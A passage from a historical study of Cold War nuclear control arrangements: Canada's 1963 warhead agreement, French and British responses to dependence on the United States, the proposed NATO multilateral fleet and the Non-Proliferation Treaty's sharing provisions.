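The dispute determined when the government fell. It caused the press release and Harkness's resignation, and it gave ministers who already doubted Diefenbaker a reason to act. But he had lost his majority in mid-1962, so the opposition parties could defeat him whenever they voted together. The historian Janice Cavell adds that the government by then faced many other controversies, several over foreign policy. If Diefenbaker had still had the huge majority he won in 1958, he might have survived the same quarrel, although the split in his cabinet would still have hurt him.

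The nuclear issue is also hard to separate from the doubts about Diefenbaker's leadership. Harkness wanted the warheads, but he also objected to the prime minister's refusal to decide. Historians long relied on a memorandum Harkness wrote that August, which gives only his side. Stevenson uses Green's letters and the newly opened files to defend Diefenbaker in part, and argues that the Kennedy administration campaigned to destabilise him.

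His best evidence is a memorandum of 21 January in which Lawrence Legere, a White House official, advised Kennedy to make no concessions. Legere wrote that this was easy to justify militarily and could also "materially enhance Diefenbaker's difficulties" before an election. The memorandum shows that the White House saw a political advantage in refusing to compromise, but not that it planned the government's collapse.

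Reports conflict on Rusk's role in the press release. *Discreet Silence* (1963), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, relayed American claims that neither Kennedy nor Rusk had been directly involved, but Time reported that Rusk had approved the release. The US government probably meant to embarrass Diefenbaker, but may not have expected his government to fall within a week.

### The agreement of August 1963

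Pearson and Kennedy agreed in May to begin talks without delay, and their governments exchanged notes on 16 August. The terms resembled the joint control that Diefenbaker had described three years earlier. Americans would keep custody of the warheads, and Canadian forces could fire them only if both governments agreed. The N.Z. Press Association's *Canada's H-Bombs* quotes Pearson as saying that the arrangement did not increase the number of governments with nuclear weapons "at their independent disposal". He also said that if Canada wished to end the agreement, "we would write another Note".

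The two leaders also expected to set up a hotline so they could consult almost immediately. The National Security Archive describes American commitments to consult Canada like those made to Britain, with more specific understandings about NORAD's air defence weapons.

It was harder for the Americans to keep custody of Genie than of Bomarc, because Canadian crews took the rocket into the air. During the Ottawa talks, Ross Campbell had seemed surprised but reassured to hear that American control continued even over armed aircraft on high alert. The State Department observer at the German air base had been much less confident that April that it did.

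The Bomarc warheads arrived in January 1964 and the Genies by 1965. Canada now had a formal veto over the weapons assigned to its own forces, and since Canadians manned the missiles and aircraft, it could also have tried to stop a launch by ordering them not to take part. But it would have had very little time to do either. When Kennedy visited NORAD in June 1963, the staff acted out a Soviet attack in which Washington and Ottawa confirmed the use of nuclear weapons, and NORAD's regional commanders received their authority about four minutes after the first missile warning. The script shows that the planners expected the prime minister to confirm a decision more than to debate it, though a demonstration does not prove that anyone could have reached both leaders that quickly.

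The veto also did not cover every nuclear weapon that might explode over Canada. Since 1957 Canada had let American interceptors carrying Genies into its southern airspace once an air defence warning was in force, and their crews did not need Canadian consent for each shot. Canada could withdraw or change this permission in advance, but refusing to fire its own Genies would not have stopped American crews from firing theirs over Canada.

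So Canada gained a real but narrow veto over its own forces. Its power to refuse the warheads altogether had been stronger, because it had kept them out for four years, or nearly so if Hull was right about North Bay. Canada did not gain assured access to the warheads, but this probably mattered less than it did in Europe, because the Canadian weapons protected American bomber bases and a president would have had little reason to withhold them during an attack.

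Canada retired its Bomarcs in 1972 and its last Genies in 1984, as newer fighters without a nuclear role replaced the Voodoos. Both weapons were old by then, so it is hard to know how Washington would have reacted if Pearson had sent his other note in the 1960s.

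## French and British answers to dependence on the United States, 1957–1966

Canada could reasonably expect an American president to release its warheads in a war, but French leaders doubted that the president would use nuclear weapons for France. They therefore built weapons they could fire without American consent. Britain already had such weapons, but in 1962 it learned how much it depended on the United States for a way to deliver them.

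### Why France doubted the promise

Some French officers doubted American nuclear commitments before General Charles de Gaulle returned to power in 1958. One of them, Colonel Pierre Gallois, had worked at NATO headquarters in 1953 and 1954 on adapting the allied armies to nuclear weapons, according to Le Rubicon's *Défense européenne vers la fin d'une dissuasion française chimiquement pure* (2024). In an interview with WGBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, a French officer who was apparently Gallois recalled concluding there that the Americans would try to reduce their nuclear commitments once Soviet weapons could reach the United States. He said that General Lauris Norstad, later NATO's supreme commander, agreed and told him to warn the French government.

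The officer spent four hours one night in 1956 persuading the prime minister, Guy Mollet. Mollet protested that he had just campaigned for peace in Algeria, lower taxes and disarmament. The officer replied that Mollet had already fooled the voters on the first two. By this account, a defence council decided that July to develop atomic weapons, although the official decision to test one came only in April 1958.

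The Suez crisis of late 1956 strengthened the case for French nuclear weapons, but French accounts differ on how. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *French nuclear deterrence and Europe* treats the crisis as proof that France had lost its strategic autonomy. François de Rose, interviewed for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, thought French politicians had learned from it that Moscow could threaten them, but he did not think it had made the French question America's commitment to Europe.

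In September 1958, de Gaulle proposed that the United States, Britain and France take "joint decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons (*De Gaulle's NATO Policy in Perspective*, 1967). A year later, President Eisenhower offered him American weapons on condition that the Americans held the keys. De Gaulle refused to have bombs in France unless France controlled them. He said any attacker had to know that France would strike back without waiting for outside permission (de Gaulle, *Mémoires d'espoir*, 1970).

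That is de Gaulle's version, published eleven years later. Eisenhower's report, in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, is calmer. He had promised that the United States would consult its main allies before using nuclear weapons, except in a surprise attack, and de Gaulle "seemed to be satisfied". But de Gaulle also told him that France would go on making its own nuclear weapons.

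De Gaulle gave the argument most fully to President Kennedy in Paris in the summer of 1961. The American record, Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961), has him reasoning roughly as follows:

1. When the allies organised NATO's defences, the United States had a practical monopoly of nuclear weapons, so it was natural for Europe to rely on them.
2. Now the Soviet Union and the United States could each destroy the other.
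3. An American president would therefore find it extremely difficult to use nuclear weapons first, especially if the Soviets attacked Europe with conventional forces.
4. If both sides used only short-range nuclear weapons, they would lay waste to Europe and leave their own countries untouched.
5. France therefore had to be responsible for its own defence, within the alliance but no longer under American command.

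His foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, had been blunter that April, telling the American ambassador that it was unrealistic to expect the United States to launch strategic weapons "merely because Germany or France were being overrun" (Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to the Department of State*).

De Gaulle thought nobody could know when the United States would use its nuclear weapons for Europe, not that it never would. He told Kennedy that he would not know either if he were in Kennedy's place. People often credit him with asking whether Kennedy would trade New York for Paris. The published record of their conversation does not contain the phrase, though it omits several classified passages.

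Kennedy replied that losing Europe's people and resources would mean certain defeat for the United States. American troops were in Europe so that any attack on the allies would automatically be an attack on the United States. "Since you say so, Mr. President, I believe you", de Gaulle answered, but he then asked whether one could still be certain. The troops made the promise more believable, because a president could hardly ignore the deaths of thousands of American soldiers. But de Gaulle could not know from their presence whether the president would respond by striking the Soviet Union or by fighting a longer war in Europe.

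Kennedy also asked why Germany should trust a French guarantee if France could not trust an American one. De Gaulle said that the Rhine was much narrower than the Atlantic. According to Politique Internationale's *Le parachute de secours*, in 1964 he instructed French forces to consider France threatened as soon as an enemy entered West Germany or the Benelux countries. France's proximity to Germany strengthened its case, but a French president would still have had to risk the destruction of Paris to defend Hamburg. The same difficulty returned with France's offer to its allies in 2026.

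At the end of the visit, Kennedy promised to consult France before using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, unless an attack was so imminent that it threatened American survival (Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961)). De Gaulle welcomed the promise, but it did not meet his main concern, because a president could consult an ally and still decide not to fire.

De Gaulle made his doubts about American protection public at a press conference on 14 January 1963, which the radio reporter Courrière covered in *Conférence de presse de Charles De Gaulle* (1963). He said that American nuclear weapons remained the essential guarantee of world peace, and that Kennedy had just used them with determination over Cuba. But nobody in the world, particularly in America, could say whether, where, when or how far the United States would use them to defend Europe.

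### Gallois's arithmetic

Eisenhower asked what use a French force could be when it could never match the Soviet one. De Gaulle answered that it was enough to be able to kill the enemy once, even if the enemy could kill France ten times over. Gallois, by then a retired general, had turned this idea into a theory that a small force can deter a large state if the damage it threatens exceeds what the large state would gain by attacking.

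The American lawyer Richard Peet gave a sympathetic account of the French theory of deterrence in *De Gaulle's Force de Dissuasion* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1964). He explained that the Soviet Union might accept losing twenty million people and a third of its industry to destroy the United States, but would hardly accept such losses to destroy France. France could therefore deter an attack with a smaller force than the United States needed. Peet added that deterrence requires both the weapons and the will to use them.

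Suppose the attacker values the conquest of France at 10 units. It is deterred if

*damage × chance that the defender retaliates > 10.*

The figures below are invented, and "damage" means the destruction a country's weapons would cause after losses to the attacker's first strike and air defences.

| Threat the attacker faces | Damage | Chance of retaliation | Expected loss | Deterred? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
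| Whole French force gets through | 30 | 100% | 30 | yes |
| Half of it gets through | 15 | 100% | 15 | yes |
| Half of it gets through, and France may not fire | 15 | 50% | 7.5 | no |
| American force, but its use is very doubtful | 300 | 5% | 15 | yes |

The top two rows show Gallois's argument that France can deter an attacker without parity, even after losing half its force, provided the attacker is sure France will retaliate.

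The French sociologist Raymond Aron attacked that proviso in *Le Grand Débat* (1963). He thought Gallois had ignored how unequal the two sides were, though he did not oppose a French force as such. If France carried out its threat, it would wound the Soviet Union, which would then wipe out France. A French president whose army was losing but whose cities still stood (the third row of the table) would have much to lose by firing, and Soviet leaders would know it.

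One of Gallois's examples has this weakness. He thought that if Hungary had been able to inflict "three 'Hiroshimas'" on the Soviet Union in November 1956, Moscow would probably have negotiated instead of crushing the uprising. He may have been right, since governments are often more cautious about nuclear weapons than a calculation of expected losses implies. But the Hungarian leaders would have had to convince Moscow that they would rather see Budapest destroyed than occupied.

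The bottom row is also a problem for Gallois, because the American arsenal was so large that even a one-in-twenty chance of its use might have deterred an attack on France. Gallois avoided this conclusion by arguing that no aggressor would take seriously a nuclear threat made to protect another country, which puts the chance at zero. De Gaulle never went that far. He said the American promise still had some force, and on that view the French bomb was insurance in case the promise failed.

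### The American case against small forces

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, made the best-known case against national nuclear forces in a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, in June 1962. He called small nuclear forces operating independently "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". He hoped that in a nuclear war the United States could strike Soviet military targets and spare the cities, which would give the Soviets a reason to spare Western cities. An ally that fired at Moscow on its own would remove that reason. McNamara soon explained that he had not meant Britain, which planned its bomber attacks with the United States.

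The columnist Walter Lippmann argued that the West, like a car on a mountain road, was safer with one driver than with three people grabbing the wheel. Although Aron criticized Gallois, he replied that this was "expecting a lot" of passengers who did not know where the driver meant to go.

The Americans also wanted stronger conventional forces in Europe, so that NATO could resist an attack without immediately using nuclear weapons. Kennedy wanted this partly for control, because small American units held nuclear weapons and a local clash might lead to their use. Hoffmann (1964), in *De Gaulle, Europe, and the Atlantic Alliance*, explained that the plan alarmed Europeans because those who remembered 1914 and 1939 did not see a war confined to Europe as limited, even if Washington might. The plan also seemed to lower the risk to an attacker while leaving Europeans in as much danger as before.

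McNamara was right that an uncoordinated French strike could have ruined any attempt at restraint. But this argument could not persuade de Gaulle to give up his nuclear force, because he wanted it partly to be able to upset American plans.

### The force France built

France tested its first atomic bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and put its first nuclear-armed Mirage IV bomber on alert in 1964. *Unfit for purpose*, a critical history of the programme, gives the planned force as 40 bombs and 36 aircraft in nine squadrons. Each bomb yielded around 60 kilotons, several times more than the Hiroshima bomb but far less than a Thor warhead.

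In April 1959 the air force had based the size of the independent force, about 40 bombers, on a joint attack with the United States and Britain on twenty Soviet cities, of which France would destroy two. In the same note, it estimated that France would need at least 316 bombers to get through Soviet air defences on its own, and dismissed the idea as not credible.

The aircraft were also smaller than the planners had wanted. In August 1959 the armed forces minister cancelled a larger model that might have needed American engines. The version France bought had to refuel in the air and could not have flown home after an attack. General Grimal, the air force's second-in-command, accepted tankers with serious defects because crews would refuel on the way to a target only when using "the weapon of despair". The United States eventually sold France twelve good tankers.

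According to *Unfit for purpose*, the bomber could not reach Moscow even with refuelling from tankers. The route from the base at Cambrai was about 1,650 miles, and refuelling extended the bomber's range by about 300 miles, which left 1,350 miles to fly on a full load of 15,000 litres. At 17.5 litres a mile, that fuel would have lasted about 860 miles. Other Soviet cities were closer, and Soviet leaders might not have wanted to risk losing one by relying on a fuel calculation. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with de Gaulle's private remarks that deterrence required the ability to kill a quarter or half of the Russian population.

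Several French officials were sceptical. In July 1959 Francis Perrin, one of the two heads of the atomic energy commission, warned de Gaulle that a few bombs risked creating a "dangerous illusion of force and independence". In 1961 General André Puget, chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, wrote that the Mirage force had no national deterrent value but would be a trump card with France's allies. Hervé Alphand, the ambassador in Washington, wrote in 1962 that the force was mostly meant to trigger the use of American weapons without consulting the Americans.

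De Gaulle made a similar argument in 1963, when he told his minister Alain Peyrefitte that the alliance did not oblige the Americans to be at France's side right away, and that the French force was "the starter". If France fired first, the United States might have to follow before the war destroyed it too. This idea explains the use of a small force better than Gallois's arithmetic does, but it is also much more dangerous. A French president could launch the bombers without permission, but their effect still depended on the American arsenal whose use France doubted.

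The French programme ran far over budget. The United States would not supply enriched uranium, so France had to build its own enrichment plant at Pierrelatte for the hydrogen bomb. By withholding materials, the United States could slow the programme and raise its cost, but could not stop it.

### Skybolt and Nassau

Britain had clear authority to order its V-bombers to attack, but improving Soviet air defences were making them more vulnerable. It was counting on the American Skybolt missile to let them attack from a distance.

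In late 1962 the Kennedy administration decided to cancel Skybolt because the missile was expensive, had failed its early tests, and was not needed alongside other American missiles. McNamara told the British defence minister, Peter Thorneycroft, in London on 11 December. The decision threatened to leave Britain without an effective deterrent by the end of the decade, even though the United States had not refused it permission to fire any weapon. *De Gaulle Is Like Mao*, a comment in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, called the cancellation "excellent proof" of the danger of relying on other states' goodwill.

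Kennedy and Harold Macmillan met at Nassau in the Bahamas a week later. Kennedy offered to share the cost of finishing Skybolt, but Macmillan wanted Polaris, the submarine missile. They agreed that the United States would sell Britain the missiles and Britain would build the submarines and warheads. In return, Britain would assign the submarines to NATO and use them for the alliance's defence, except where its government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake.

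That exception gave Britain assured access in the strict sense, which Italy, Turkey and Canada lacked. The British government alone would judge whether the condition applied, and British crews would operate the submarines, so Britain could fire even if the Americans stayed out of a war that threatened Britain's survival.

Kennedy offered France a similar arrangement. Time's *France* reported that when a journalist reminded de Gaulle of the offer at a New Year reception, he replied, "Are you really sure?" He turned it down at his press conference, arguing that France had neither the submarines to launch Polaris nor the thermonuclear warheads to arm it, and would probably have its own missiles by the time it had both. He also doubted that a country could take its weapons back from an allied force during a nuclear war. That objection was fair against a force under foreign command but weaker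 against Britain's submarines, whose captains would answer to London.

Kennedy acknowledged that France was behind Britain and might not have a suitable warhead for years, according to a French official's report of a conversation with him published by CVCE (2001), an archive of documents on European integration. The official sensed that the United States might reconsider its refusal to help the French programme. Later in 1963, Time's *Cold War* described Washington as willing to share nuclear know-how if France accepted some form of multilateral force, such as the mixed-crew fleet the Americans were then promoting. De Gaulle had not asked for help and did not want it on those terms.

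De Gaulle also used the January press conference to oppose British entry into the Common Market. He feared that an enlarged market would dissolve into a "colossal Atlantic community under American dependence and direction" (de Gaulle (1963), in *Press conference held by General de Gaulle*). His main objections to British entry were economic, and he did not mention Nassau in this remark, but he saw a danger of dependence on the United States in both.

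The French and British governments disagreed about which kind of dependence was tolerable. A state can depend on another for release, meaning it cannot use a weapon until the other agrees, or for supply, meaning the other makes the weapon or keeps it working. Britain had depended on the United States for both with Thor, but with Polaris it depended on it only for supply, which Macmillan thought acceptable.

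The arrangement continues with Trident, the successor to Polaris. In *United Kingdom*, Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral and submarine commander who oversaw nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, writes that Britain has title to 58 missiles in a pool it shares with the US Navy in Georgia, where the missiles also go for maintenance. But he writes that only the prime minister, or a deputy if the prime minister is dead, can authorise a launch. The missiles have no permissive action links, and each submarine carries everything it needs to fire, in case an attack destroys the government. If the United States stopped maintaining the missiles, Britain's force would decay, but the submarine at sea would not immediately lose the ability to fire.

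Supply still gives the supplier influence. The United States cancelled Skybolt, a missile Britain was relying on, for its own reasons, and at Nassau it made assigning British forces to NATO one of the terms for supplying Polaris as a replacement. France avoided most of this influence by making its own bombs and aircraft, but its bombers needed American-built tankers.

### France leaves the integrated command

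France had meanwhile limited American nuclear weapons on its soil. Prospect's *The way we were* tells how de Gaulle asked Norstad in 1958 where the American weapons in France were and what they were aimed at. Norstad would not answer, even in private, and de Gaulle told him that no French leader would hear such a reply again. The story may be embellished, but de Gaulle did refuse to accept American stockpiles without a French share in their control, so in 1959 Norstad began moving about 200 American aircraft with nuclear missions from France to Britain and West Germany.

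In Germany, France accepted the American custody of warheads that it refused at home. Like other allied divisions in the area, French divisions there had Honest John rockets, with two batteries of four launchers each. The United States supplied the rockets and kept the warheads in American depots, according to Theatrum Belli's *Le nucléaire dans l'armée de Terre*. France, like Britain, probably objected less to an American veto when the weapons were meant for a common NATO battle.

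De Gaulle ended the arrangement in March 1966. He wrote to President Johnson that France would again exercise full sovereignty over its territory, leave NATO's integrated command and stop placing forces at NATO's disposal. France remained in the alliance and promised to fight beside any member that suffered an unprovoked attack (Theatrum Belli's *Le général de Gaulle retire la France du commandement intégré de l'OTAN*). NATO's headquarters and the foreign troops had to leave France.

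In *Address given by René Pleven to the French National Assembly* (1966), the former defence minister attacked the decision and complained that France had consulted nobody. He said American and Canadian forces would go without one Russian soldier leaving Poland or Hungary in return (French text published by CVCE).

American officials had a different complaint, which they had already made after the January 1963 press conference. They said de Gaulle could act independently only because the American nuclear shield protected him anyway, according to *U.S. Will Not Try To Punish De Gaulle*, a newspaper report in Papers Past. The complaint had some merit, because the United States could not defend West Germany without also keeping Soviet forces away from France. It could not easily withdraw that protection from France alone, so France lost less security by leaving than a state on the front line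 would have.

The French divisions in Germany lost their American warheads. The French army then had no nuclear weapons until France began to replace its Honest John rockets with its own Pluton missile in the 1970s.

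## The proposed multilateral fleet and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1960–1968

France and Britain had their own nuclear forces. The United States proposed a Multilateral Force (MLF) for allies that had none, above all West Germany. The MLF was to be a fleet of missile ships that several NATO members would own, man and control together. It was the only serious plan for several states to own and operate nuclear weapons jointly. The allies argued about it for five years but never built it, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then ruled out joint ownership of nuclear warheads.

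### Twenty-five ships and 200 missiles

Christian Herter, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, made the first offer in December 1960. A chronology by the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium (2018) describes it as five American nuclear submarines with Polaris missiles under NATO command. Kustnetsov (2004), in *The Multilateral Force debates*, adds that the submarines would have carried eighty missiles and that Herter wanted the Europeans to devise a system for managing them.

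The fleet's purpose was more political than military, since the United States would still have held about 95 per cent of NATO's nuclear weapons. Washington hoped that a share in the fleet would reassure allies who doubted its promise to defend them, and would discourage them from building their own bombs. The Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question* quotes President Kennedy telling Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko that Washington intended the fleet partly to make Germany less likely to demand its own nuclear weapons.

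Kennedy changed the proposed fleet from submarines to surface ships in early 1963. Max Frankel of the New York Times wrote a mock obituary for the plan, reprinted in NATO's *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT* (2018), in which he said that Admiral Hyman Rickover had persuaded Kennedy not to let foreign crews aboard American nuclear submarines. Kennedy, Frankel wrote, then got the Navy to find that a surface fleet would be better. The West Germans were sceptical about the change.

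The new design had 25 ships, each carrying eight Polaris missiles, for a total of 200 missiles and a cost of $5 billion. The Press' *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals* (1963) reported that the ships would probably be redesigned cargo vessels, and that either NATO or a consortium of the participating members would own the ships and missiles. West Germany offered to match the American contribution, so each country would have paid 40 per cent, or about $2 billion.

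Each crew would have included officers and men from several of the owners' navies, partly to make it hard for any one country to take a ship home or fire its missiles alone. Keeping the missiles at sea would also have spared governments protests like those the Jupiter bases had caused in Italy.

Field Marshal Montgomery, the British wartime commander, called the idea "utter and complete poppycock" in the House of Lords and, Time reported, asked how a ship could fight with a crew that was one-third Portuguese, one-third Belgian and one-third Danish. Kennedy had ordered a trial shortly before his death. From July 1964, sailors from Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Italy, Greece and Turkey made up half the crew of an American destroyer, the USS Biddle, later renamed the Ricketts. The ship took part in Mediterranean exercises and toured the participating countries' ports until December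 1965. According to Kustnetsov, the crew worked well together. The trial answered Montgomery's objection, at least for a destroyer in peacetime, but it could not show how the governments would decide to fire a nuclear missile.

### Whose consent a launch would need

The governments never settled who would have to agree before the fleet could fire its missiles. Kennedy's instructions to his negotiators in early 1963 provided for a committee that could fire them only by unanimous vote. Frankel described a looser rule that required the agreement of the American president and the leaders of at least two other participating countries, through a system that nobody had yet devised.

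Eight countries eventually took part in the working group that tried to draft the fleet's charter in Paris. Suppose all eight had joined, and that each of the seven allies had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to fire, independently of the others. These figures are invented, but they show how much depended on the rule:

| Rule | Chance of firing if Washington agrees | Chance of firing if Washington refuses |
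| --- | --- | --- |
| All eight must agree | 48% | 0% |
| The American president and any two allies must agree | over 99% | 0% |
| Any five of the eight must agree | over 99% | 97% |

Under the unanimity rule, if seven allies were each fairly willing to fire but decided independently, at least one would have blocked a launch about half the time. Blocks would probably have been less frequent than that, because an attack on all of the allies would push them towards the same decision. Still, a fleet with eight vetoes would have been less likely to fire than an American submarine that needed only the president's order. The Germans worried that other Europeans could veto the use of nuclear weapons on German territory.

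The zeros do not depend on the invented figures, because as long as the American veto remained, the MLF gave its members no assured access, however many ships they paid for. At most, it gave each of them a veto over the fleet's own missiles. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer nevertheless accepted the principle of American consent in April 1963.

The allies would have had assured access only under a rule without an American veto, and then only as a group. Under the five-vote rule, West Germany would have needed four other allies to fire over an American refusal. American law also reserved complete weapons for American forces, so Congress, which included some of the plan's firmest opponents, would have had to change the law.

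The Soviet Union expected the veto to disappear anyway. In April 1963 its ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that West Germany's first step would be to replace unanimity with majority voting and so "eliminate the US veto", according to the American record used in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017). The fear had some basis. *Germany and MLF*, a commentary in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, noted that the West German defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, talked openly of persuading Washington to give up its veto once the fleet was in service.

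### The European clause

Some supporters of a united Europe, including Jean Monnet, hoped that the MLF would eventually become a European force, and a provision for this became known as the European clause. In theory it would have solved the voting problem, because a single European government would have replaced national vetoes and could have fired without American consent. But there was no European government, and the clause made opponents more suspicious that the American veto was temporary.

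American officials wanted to encourage European unity without promising to give up their veto. They eventually separated two questions that the clause had joined. A European federation that included Britain or France could inherit that country's nuclear weapons, but it could not gain control of American ones. President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told him that no president would let another government decide when the United States was fighting a nuclear war. In September 1966 William Foster, the American disarmament chief, assured Dobrynin that the United States would never surrender the veto.

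### What West Germany wanted

Ludwig Erhard, who succeeded Adenauer in October 1963, supported the MLF more strongly. He and his ministers saw it as a way to tie the United States to West Germany's defence, and German politicians described it as an answer to their quest for nuclear "equality". His opponents in his own camp, led by the former defence minister Franz Josef Strauss, preferred to build a strong Europe around France and Germany. De Gaulle had offered West Germany a part in a French-led force. The Franco-German treaty of January 1963 worried Washington, and according to the Wilson Center, Rusk suspected that it contained a secret nuclear clause.

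The American government thought a share in the fleet would satisfy German ambitions, while the British government argued that even limited participation would encourage Germans to want more. Von Hassel's remarks about the veto support the British view, as does Erhard's suggestion in the autumn of 1964 that West Germany and the United States might go ahead alone if the other allies would not join. Johnson warned him not to pursue it. But in September 1966 Erhard told Johnson that nobody expected "a hardware solution" (jointly owned weapons) any longer, so long as Germans knew what voice they would have in nuclear strategy. This suggests that his government mainly wanted standing and influence, which it could get in other ways.

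Johnson both sympathized with the Germans and distrusted them. He thought the United States should treat them as equals, but said that they had gone wrong twice in his lifetime and "we've got to be sure that this doesn't happen again". In April 1964 he wanted an agreement by the end of the year, though he told officials not to force it on the allies.

### The British alternative

At Nassau in 1962, Britain accepted the idea of a multilateral force in return for Polaris, but it disliked the proposed surface fleet. The fleet would require money and sailors that Britain could not spare, to deal with a German threat that the British government did not think existed. But the government also feared that Britain would lose influence if it stayed out.

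Harold Wilson's Labour government, which took office in October 1964, therefore proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force (ANF). It would have combined:

- most of Britain's V-bombers
- Britain's Polaris submarines
- at least as many American Polaris submarines
- a mixed-crew element in which allies without nuclear weapons could take part
- any forces that France chose to contribute

The plan would have reduced the jointly owned ships to one part of a force in which Britain and the United States supplied most of the weapons. Wilson could also tell his party that Britain was placing its deterrent under NATO, with the allies sharing the cost.

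Alberque writes that Johnson considered the plan unworkable because whatever suited West Germany would be unacceptable to Britain, and vice versa. But it gave the allies a second proposal to discuss, which took more than a year. Strauss joked that the ANF, which was never built, had torpedoed the multilateral fleet, which had never sailed.

### Why Johnson let the plan lapse

In December 1964, a few days before Wilson visited Washington, Johnson removed the deadline and told his officials to stop pressing the allies. He then leaked his classified instructions to a newspaper so that Moscow and the MLF's supporters in the State Department would know about the change.

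By then the plan, which was supposed to unite the alliance, was dividing it. France had tolerated German participation until that October, but when an agreement looked close, it threatened to leave NATO and disrupt the Common Market if West Germany joined. France was also pressing Erhard to accept lower grain prices, which would hurt German farmers before an election. Britain remained reluctant, Belgium and others were lukewarm, and Greece and Turkey wanted the United States to pay their share. Johnson faced opposition from Congress, from officers who saw little military value in the ships, and from officials who preferred a treaty with Moscow to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

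Soviet leaders had not always objected to the MLF so strongly. The Polish leader Władysław Gomułka told his party in November 1964 that Nikita Khrushchev had privately believed the MLF would not change the balance of forces and might even keep West Germany from getting its own bomb. Gomułka disagreed, and his speech, in the NATO collection, was a critic's explanation of why Khrushchev's recent removal was justified. The Soviet line hardened after the removal. In December Gromyko told Rusk that Moscow would regard the MLF "in whatever form" as a hostile act.

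Johnson did not formally cancel the plan. Continuing to discuss it helped Erhard resist German politicians who wanted to move closer to France, and some American officials kept promoting it without Johnson's knowledge. When Johnson and Erhard met in December 1965, their communiqué did not mention the fleet, which prompted Frankel to write that the plan was dead.

### The bargain over the treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. But the two governments disagreed about whether a country could share in a weapon without acquiring it.

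The American draft treaty of August 1965 prohibited transferring nuclear weapons into the "national control" of a state that had none, and anything else that would give another state or organisation independent power to use them. A multilateral force (MLF) with an American veto would have met both conditions. The Soviet draft, a month later, denied non-nuclear states even "the right to participate in the ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons. Spurgeon Keeny, on the White House staff, thought this language would prohibit NATO's existing arrangements as well, but that Moscow might drop it if Washington gave up the MLF.

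The two governments made roughly that trade in New York in September 1966. The Soviet negotiators dropped their language against "participation", "access" and the "emplacement" of weapons in allied countries. The Americans accepted wording that prohibited transfers to a group of states. Gromyko also agreed that the treaty should cover warheads and not the missiles or aircraft that carried them. The allies could therefore keep the aircraft they had for carrying American bombs, and Britain could go on buying Polaris missiles for its own warheads.

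Rusk assured Johnson that the treaty text would not disturb existing arrangements or prevent NATO from setting up a nuclear planning committee, which ultimately replaced the proposed fleet. He also said it would still allow a multilateral body with contributions from non-nuclear states, provided that the body did not own the warheads. That claim is hard to reconcile with the American negotiators' agreement that the treaty would prohibit anything resembling the MLF. Even if Rusk was right, a fleet with American-owned warheads would have left its members in much the same position as Italy with the Jupiters.

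### What Articles I and II prohibit

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Under Article I, these states may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly. The phrase covers an alliance or a jointly owned fleet as well as a single country. The nuclear-weapon states also may not help a non-nuclear state to make or acquire such weapons. Under Article II, non-nuclear states may not receive nuclear weapons or control over them, make them, or seek help in making them.

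The United States explained its reading to its allies and, on 28 April 1967, to the Soviet delegation. It argued that:

- the treaty did not cover aircraft, missiles and other delivery systems, so long as no warheads came with them
- allies could consult and plan together, provided no transfer of weapons or control resulted
- placing American weapons in allied countries involved no transfer "unless and until a decision were made to go to war"
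- the treaty would no longer apply once that decision had been made

The Soviet delegation took the document without comment. American officials had hoped for this, because they wanted Soviet "silence, or non-contradiction" when they later explained the treaty in public. Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, acknowledged in 1968 that Moscow had not endorsed NATO's arrangements and could not be expected to be bound by one side's interpretation.

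### Whether nuclear sharing is legal

Many parties to the treaty consider nuclear sharing illegal. They argue that placing a bomb in another country transfers it, that training allied crews to use it does the same, and that joint planning gives the host some control. The NATO states reply that a transfer requires handing over control, which the United States keeps in peacetime. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2026) tests both positions against international law's rules for interpreting treaties.

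She finds that the text does not settle the question. "Transfer" can mean moving something from one place to another, or handing over possession or control of it. Critics can point out that Article I mentions "control" separately, which suggests that a transfer need not include it. But the drafters may have wanted to prohibit handing over control even when the weapon itself did not move. The treaty's purpose of preventing proliferation does not settle it either, since the two sides disagree about what counts as proliferation.

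The negotiating record could resolve the ambiguity only if it showed an understanding that all the negotiating states shared, and Hood concludes that it does not. The NATO allies, the Soviet Union and some other delegations knew of the American reading, but the United States did not publish it until eight days after the treaty opened for signature, by which time 56 states had signed. A Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that Sweden had signed without knowing of it. However, India complained during the negotiations that the text did not cover stationing weapons in other countries or training foreign troops to use them. This supports part of the American case, because it shows that a critic of sharing had noticed the same gap.

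Alberque, who worked for NATO but wrote in a personal capacity, reaches the firmer conclusion that the two superpowers deliberately wrote Articles I and II to let NATO's arrangements continue. His evidence is persuasive about what American negotiators intended and what Soviet negotiators would tolerate, but weaker as a legal argument, because a private understanding between two governments cannot show what the other signatories thought they were signing.

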